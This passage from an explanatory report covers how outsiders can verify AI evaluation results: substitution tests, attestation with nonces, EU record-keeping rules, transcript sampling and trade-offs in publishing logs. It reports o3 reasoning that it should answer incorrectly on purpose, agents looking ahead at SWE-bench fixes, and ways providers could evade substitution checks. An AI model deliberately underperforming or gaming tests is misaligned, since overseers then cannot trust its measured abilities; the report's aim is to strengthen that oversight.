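where the three terms are the average similarity within the reference set, within the hosted set and between the two. If two reference answers agree in 12 positions on average, two hosted answers in 14, and a mixed pair in only 10, then *D* is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. For identical models, *D* should be close to 0. To find out how large it can be by chance, the evaluator repeatedly compares the reference model with itself. The hosted model fails if chance would produce such a large distance less than 5% of the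 time.

In simulations, the test detected these changes:

| Change | Share of tests that detected it |
|---|---|
| Quantisation or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) | 77.4% (median) |
| Light fine-tuning | More than 50% |
| A different model, except for swaps between two Llama models | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | 76% |

The test was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It is also more likely to miss a swap between two Llama models, and a provider could save a lot of money by replacing the 70B version with the 8B one.

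Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Quantisation, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings can also cause a failure, so failing the test doesn't prove dishonesty. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its versions passed. The paper discloses his connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

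A test like this might have helped settle the dispute over the online version of Reflection 70B, because users could have compared its outputs with those of the model they suspected was behind it.

### Substitutions that the tests miss

The test gets much weaker if the provider substitutes only some of the answers. *D* is a squared distance, so if a tenth of the answers come from the cheaper model, *D* shrinks to a hundredth of its full value. In the example, it would fall from 6 to 0.06, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. *API-TAIL* therefore measures how surprising each response is under the claimed model. Changing the claimed model's settings shifts all the responses together, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that stay unusual at any temperature.

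Tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider. According to *CertClaim* (2026), the usual tests compare the service with one reference configuration, so a provider that changes only its system prompt may appear to have swapped the model. *CertClaim* raises the same objection to *AgentProv* (2026), which tests agents by how often they choose each of several tools that do the same job. A new system prompt could change those choices too.

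For a closed model, the evaluator has no independent reference. The best substitute is a set of earlier outputs from the same service, which can reveal a change but not whether the first model was the right one. In the earlier example, where the model behind the name gpt-5.5 was updated, the team could send the same 25 prompts ten times on Monday and ten times on Wednesday and compare the answers. But two versions of one model may be as hard to tell apart as two Llama models, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out an update.

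The provider might also recognise the test prompts and send them to the named model. Test prompts taken from the evaluation itself would be harder to recognise.

### Showing that an output is new

An old answer from the right model can pass a statistical test, and an old attestation still has a valid signature. To show that an output is new, the evaluator generates a nonce, which is an unpredictable random value, just before the run and makes the result depend on it. A recording from last month can't contain the right value because the value didn't exist yet.

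With an enclave, the verifier sends the nonce and the processor includes it in the signed report. According to Bicakci, the verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the measurement matches the approved software and that the nonce is fresh. Schnabl and colleagues leave replay protection out of their published protocol, so someone could present an old signed result as new. They acknowledge that a real system needs this protection.

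The final statement should include the nonce along with the result. If only the start-up report includes it, the verifier knows that the enclave is running now but not that the outputs are new. The verifier would then have to inspect the measured code to make sure it doesn't serve stored responses.

In Token-DiFR, the seed can act as the nonce. If the evaluator picks a new seed for each request, a response the provider recorded with a different seed won't match the recomputed choices. In the tests on the two smaller models, Token-DiFR detected a wrong seed within about 100 to 500 tokens. This doesn't work at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect, or with activation fingerprints, because a provider can make a new fingerprint for an old text.

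An evaluator who has only ordinary access can put a random value in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, but a script could paste the value into an old answer. Making the whole task depend on the value is better. For example, the harness could draw new prices for Mei's water bottle, pet bed and office chair just before each attempt, so an old conversation would contain the wrong totals. A correct total would show that something worked out a new answer, but not which model did it. The changed prices could also make the score harder to compare with published ones.

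These checks convince only someone who knows that the value was unpredictable. A later reviewer can't tell whether the team chose the nonce before the run or wrote it into a forged log afterwards. The value should come from the reviewer or from a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes new random values. If every task depends on the beacon's value from 9:00, and a timestamping service receives the log's hash at 17:00, someone must have produced the outputs between those times. But eight hours is long enough to produce them with another model, so the reviewer still needs evidence of the model's identity. Nobody can add a nonce to a run that has already finished without one.

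*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) shows what happens when the value is predictable. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then proves a random selection of its parts. If the commitment determines the selection, a cheating provider can try different commitments until the selection misses the false part. With the settings for a 70-billion-parameter model, this takes an average of 1.019 attempts. An outside value that the provider learns only after committing prevents this search. The 1.019 average also implies that each check covers only about 2% of the parts, so a verifier would need many checks to have a good chance of catching a single false one.

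### How the methods compare

| | Attestation | Recomputation | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The provider runs the model in an enclave | The weights, plus a seed or saved fingerprints | Ordinary access and reference outputs |
| Cost | About 48 times the cost of a GPU in the prototype | One extra pass over the text that the verifier checks | Less than $1 per audit in 2024 |
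| Use with closed frontier models | Possible if the provider cooperates, but the published prototype used an 8B model | Only by the provider or someone it gives the weights to | Mainly to detect changes over time |
| What it covers | Everything that runs inside the enclave | The text that the verifier checks | The service at the time of the test |
| Can it show that outputs are new? | Yes, with a nonce in the final statement | Yes for Token-DiFR with a new seed, no for fingerprints | No |

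A team that calls GPT-5.5 through the public interface can use only the last method on its own. It could send the same set of prompts before, during and after the evaluation and publish the answers with the log. This costs little and would probably expose a switch to a very different model. The team would need OpenAI's help to show that the model was GPT-5.5 in the first place.

### Checking another country's evaluations

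*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how governments could verify each other's evaluations under a future international agreement. The governments would have to make sure that they were testing the right model, that neither side could steal secrets or interfere, and that the tests measured something useful.

Their main technical proposal is similar to Attestable Audits. An enclave on NVIDIA's GPUs would run only code that both countries had approved, and neither side would see the other's sensitive data. The countries would also check that the tested model was the one the developer had trained or deployed, so that nobody could substitute a harmless one.

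A government that wants to cheat is a much stronger attacker than a company trying to save money, and it may have the chips in its own buildings. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of these methods to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. To check for secret training runs, they also considered having a verifier rerun some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They called this "a tall order", and recomputing a model's answers would require the same kind of data centre.

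They are more hopeful about giving inspectors greater access. Physical inspections of data centres can often make up for missing technology, and interviews and whistleblower programmes can help verify many kinds of claims. An inspector who watches the staff load the model and start the test doesn't have to rely on the chip's signature alone.

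## How long records are kept and who may read them

An inspector who arrives a year after an evaluation can check only the records that the company still has and agrees to show. Nearly every check described so far depends on these records in the same way, because nobody can compare a score with deleted transcripts. For the most advanced models in the EU, a voluntary code sets a ten-year period for keeping the description of an evaluation, but it sets no period for keeping the transcripts.

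### Law and voluntary code in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, independent experts prepared it, and the Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way.

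The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluation records. Meta isn't on the list. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as helping people make chemical weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

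These commitments have been backed by enforceable law only since this summer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models, for example by demanding information or access to a model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

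### What signatories report and what they keep

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes a "Model Report" that each signatory sends to the EU's AI Office by the time it releases a model. The report includes all evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's systemic risks and explains how the signatory ran and scored each test. So a signatory that repeats an evaluation ten times can't honestly report only the best run.

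Measure 7.3 also requires some of the underlying evidence:

- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which may be single responses or an agent's whole trajectory
- any particular trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk
- a larger number of random samples, if the AI Office later asks for them

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Small and medium-sized companies may give the AI Office less detail. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

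Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after releasing the model. The measure doesn't mention transcripts. Under Measure 9.4, they keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later.

A narrow reading of these rules would let a company record that its agent succeeded in 72% of 250 attempts, describe the method in detail and delete the transcripts. But the company then couldn't supply more samples if the AI Office asked for them. The code sets no deadline for such a request, so the safest reading is that signatories should keep the transcripts for the same ten years.

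The five-year rule doesn't solve this problem, because a company may not know in time which transcripts will matter. Suppose a company evaluates a model in 2026, deletes the transcripts in 2027 and learns in 2030 that the model has caused serious harm. The company then has to keep its incident file until at least 2035, but the earlier transcripts, which might have shown the same behaviour, are gone. The code's introduction says that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident, and gives this as a reason to document that information beforehand.

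Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This keeps a company from learning the test questions and preparing its next model for them, but the company may then have no copy to compare with the evaluator's log. An evaluator who expects a dispute could let the company keep only the request identifiers, the times and a hash of each response, which would be enough to confirm the calls without keeping the questions.

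### What five transcripts can reveal

Suppose the 250 transcripts in the constructed example came from an evaluation that the code covers, and five of them are false. If the company sends the AI Office five transcripts chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is false is

$$1 - \binom{245}{5} \Big/ \binom{250}{5} = 0.097$$

or about 10%. To raise the chance to 95%, the AI Office would need 112 transcripts, which is nearly half the log.

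| False transcripts among the 250 | Chance that five random ones include at least one | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 238 |
| 5 | 10% | 112 |
| 15 | 27% | 44 |
| 50 | 68% | 14 |

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in five randomly chosen transcripts also learns little about the other 245. If 111 of the 250 were false, a random sample of five would still miss all of them slightly more than 5% of the time, so the reviewer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only that 112 or more are false.

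Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the reviewer recognises every false transcript they read. If the reviewer recognises only half, the chance of finding one in the main example drops from 10% to about 5%. The company also chooses the sample, though the AI Office could first ask for a hash of the whole log and then choose the five transcripts itself.

A sample of five transcripts is nearly useless for checking pass^5. There is an 85% chance that all five come from different tasks, in which case the reviewer can't compare two attempts at the same task. If a cache had returned the same attempt all five times for each task, the sample would usually contain no sign of it.

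The rule works much better for common problems than for rare ones. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, one model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. Five random transcripts from such a model would include a refusal at least 83% of the time, and the reviewer would know to distrust the score. Catching problems like this is closer to the rule's stated purpose, which is to help others interpret the results, not to detect fraud. CAISI warns that spot checks may not be enough for rare behaviour such as cheating. At the 0.3% rate it found on one benchmark, five transcripts would include a case only 1.5% of the time.

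The AI Office has the right to ask for more transcripts, which could make up for the small first sample of five, but it has no reason to ask if those five look clean. It could instead pick a few evaluations at random each year and request a hundred or more transcripts from each, whether or not the first five looked suspicious.

### Guidance for evaluators

Government institutes have published non-binding advice that covers the transcripts more directly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. The network has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US.

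Evaluators should keep the full logs, including the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, as well as the logs of any language model that does the grading. They should also record the model version, provider, code commit and settings, because later readers may otherwise be unable to interpret the logs.

Evaluators should label each run as debugging, development or final testing, and note how the runs are related. They should also record the settings they tried and rejected. The labels would help a reviewer who suspects that a published score is the best of several, because the reviewer could see whether multiple runs were labeled final and ask why.

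The network's advice doesn't cover how long to keep logs, who outside the team should be able to read them, or what evaluators with little money should do first. Reviewing logs and clearing them for release is probably a bigger obstacle than storing them, because it takes much more work and even long logs now take up little space.

The United States is preparing a broader set of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it as an initial public draft in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The network's July document still refers to that draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

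CAISI gives more specific advice on sharing in its earlier work on cheating. It encourages evaluators to share their transcripts so that others can look for problems and confirm that different teams ran a test under the same conditions. A team that needs to protect its test questions can share the data for a representative subset of tasks. If it can't share any transcripts, it can at least publish its settings and explain how it checked the transcripts for cheating.

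| Source | Status | What it covers | Retention period | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 7.3 | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Results, methods and at least five random samples per evaluation | None for the samples | AI Office |
| EU code, Measure 10.1 | The same | Detailed description of evaluations and results | At least 10 years after release | AI Office, on request |
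| EU code, Measure 9.4 | The same | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| International network, July 2026 | Guidance | Full logs, grading logs and settings | None | Not specified |
| CAISI's advice on cheating | Guidance | Transcripts, or a subset, or the methods | None | Other evaluators and researchers |

### The case for publishing transcripts

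The best argument for publishing logs is that outsiders can use old ones to reassess published scores, as they did after discovering that agents in SWE-bench could look ahead at the fixes. A regulator with five samples probably couldn't have done this.

It also helps to let more than one group read the transcripts. The two groups that reviewed τ-bench's airline tasks each missed or rejected some tasks that the other considered faulty. If only one group had been able to read the transcripts, its list of faulty tasks would have looked complete.

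Reading logs is usually cheaper than repeating an evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues note that a model reviewing a transcript needs to read it only a few times, while an agent may have needed thousands of steps to produce it. Publishing logs therefore lets researchers check a result even if they couldn't afford to run the test. They can also ask questions the original team didn't think of, such as how easily a customer can talk an agent into an improper refund.

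Several leaderboards, including SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, already publish logs, but companies that release new models usually don't. Kirgis and colleagues object that the public has to trust these companies' scores without evidence. They want logs to be released by default, with restricted access where necessary. They blame the slow progress on the cost of good log analysis and the lack of consequences for teams that skip it.

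### Reasons to withhold them

A transcript can contaminate later tests because it contains the test question and often the answer. Mei Davis's transcripts, for example, contain the two sums that her task requires. A company may include a transcript in a later model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model may then pass by remembering the answer. An agent with internet access could also look up the answer during the test.

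Publishers sometimes add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps people detect whether a model has trained on a file. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), warns that it is still hard to keep public text out of training data. Companies can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. The ministry concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large proportion of the test, but notes that they disagree about how much to withhold.

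This argument is weaker if the benchmark is already public, because the transcripts then add worked solutions but no new questions.

**Dangerous content.** Transcripts from tests on biological weapons or cyberattacks may contain working instructions. Transcripts from tests of a model's safeguards may show how to get around the safeguards, and publishing these transcripts would give the public what ISED calls a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". In its guide, ISED suggests telling the public how the team made and validated the test, and including some metadata and perhaps synthetic examples. A synthetic example can show what a question looks like but is not evidence of what the model did, so the team should clearly label it as synthetic.

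Logs may contain real personal data even though most customers in these tests, including Mei Davis, are invented. An agent that can browse the web may download real names and messages, and one that breaks into a real company's systems may record passwords. The team may not know such data is in the log until someone looks for it.

A full transcript may include trade secrets that competitors could copy, such as a company's system prompt, its internal tools and the way its scaffold manages a long task.

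Many providers withhold their models' raw reasoning, and a competitor could train its own model on reasoning that appeared in a published transcript. But reviewers may need the reasoning more than any other part of the record. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before they affect its actions. They cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that good physics results would be penalised and that it should deliberately answer incorrectly. In another test, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so a reader who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

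The EU code doesn't specify whether the five samples should include the model's reasoning. Measure 7.3 requires "inputs and outputs" and gives completions, generations and trajectories as examples. Elsewhere, the code says evaluation teams should receive chains of thought, another name for a model's written reasoning, where appropriate. A company could therefore argue that the samples it sends the AI Office need to contain only the visible text.

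### What a partial release costs the reviewer

A team can publish some of its tasks and withhold the rest. ISED suggests comparing a later model's scores on the two parts. If the model does much better on the published tasks, it may have trained on them.

A reviewer cannot find faults in tasks that the team withholds. Half of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had faults, so a reviewer who saw ten at random would have found about five faulty ones on average. That would have been enough to show that something was badly wrong, but the reviewer could only have estimated that between about a quarter and three quarters of the full set was faulty. The reviewer also couldn't have corrected the score, because most of the faulty tasks would have been among the other 40.

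Intended solutions help AI readers avoid false alarms, but publishing them contaminates the test even faster than publishing the questions. CAISI therefore suggests that developers could share them only on request or make them harder for automated programs to collect.

#### Redaction

Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymisation for some of these problems. It works well for names, particularly if the team uses the same substitute for each name throughout. But if the team removes anything the grader uses, the reviewer cannot repeat the grading. For example, if the team blacks out all amounts of money in Mei's transcript, nobody can check whether the agent gave her the right totals.

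Removing instructions is similarly harmful because a reviewer who can't see the rules can't tell whether an agent broke them. A language model that reviews incomplete transcripts may confidently reach the wrong conclusion. Redaction also changes the file's hash, so to let reviewers verify the remaining text, the team has to hash each part of a transcript separately before the release and publish a hash that covers all the parts.

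The team should mark every redaction and state its length and the reason for it. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the team removed something, the recording failed, or the agent wrote nothing.

#### Delay

Some information becomes less sensitive with time. A team might publish its transcripts when it retires the test, or an attack method after the developer has fixed the weakness. The EU code has a related rule for independent researchers who study a model after its release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories should let them publish their findings within 30 business days, unless a serious systemic risk justifies a longer delay.

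A short delay in publishing the log does little harm. After a long delay, the company has released the model and customers have chosen it, so a correction comes too late to affect the main decisions. The provider may also have deleted the request records that could confirm the calls, or withdrawn the model, which rules out a rerun. A team that delays publication should therefore timestamp a hash of the log immediately and ask the provider to confirm the calls while it still can.

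#### Gated access

Under gated access, only approved people can read the transcripts, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and the developers who need the details to fix a model. The trusted bodies can receive jailbreak methods and other material that would be dangerous to publish.

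The EU code makes a version of this arrangement a normal part of testing. Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The evaluators need adequate security and must agree to protect confidential information. In return, they get access to the model, relevant information such as past test results, and enough time to test it. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

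When only approved readers can see the transcripts, everyone else has to trust those readers. If two of them disagree, an outsider can't check the transcripts to decide who is right. The company may also control who gets access and what they can publish, as OpenAI did with METR's review. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which helps outsiders judge the risk of bias but doesn't give them the evidence.

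The company could make the reviewers less dependent on it by letting a regulator choose them, letting them pick transcripts directly from its systems, and agreeing in advance on the only grounds for removing anything from their report. The reviewers could then publish how many transcripts they requested, received and read.

### Matching access to the claim

How much access a reviewer needs depends on what the reviewer is supposed to confirm:

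| Reader and access | What the reader can check | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public, with the method and score only | Whether the method makes sense | That the run took place as described |
| Public, with a sample of transcripts | Common faults in tasks, grading and conduct | The choice of sample and everything outside it |
| AI Office, with an unredacted report and five samples per evaluation | Whether the company's account fits those samples | The rest of the log, unless it asks for more |
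| Approved reviewer, with the full log | Missing attempts, wrong scores, repeated responses and much of the cheating | That the log is genuine and the named model produced it |
| Approved evaluator, with the log and the model | Whether new attempts give similar results | That the provider serves the model it names |

The team could publish most of its records from Mei's benchmark. The customers are invented and the conversations are harmless, so the main reason to withhold anything is contamination. A sensible release would include all five attempts at each of ten randomly chosen tasks, rather than 50 transcripts drawn at random from the whole log, so that readers could check pass^5 on those tasks and see whether any attempts were copies. An outside body could hold the other 200 transcripts for approved reviewers for at least as long as anyone relies on the score.
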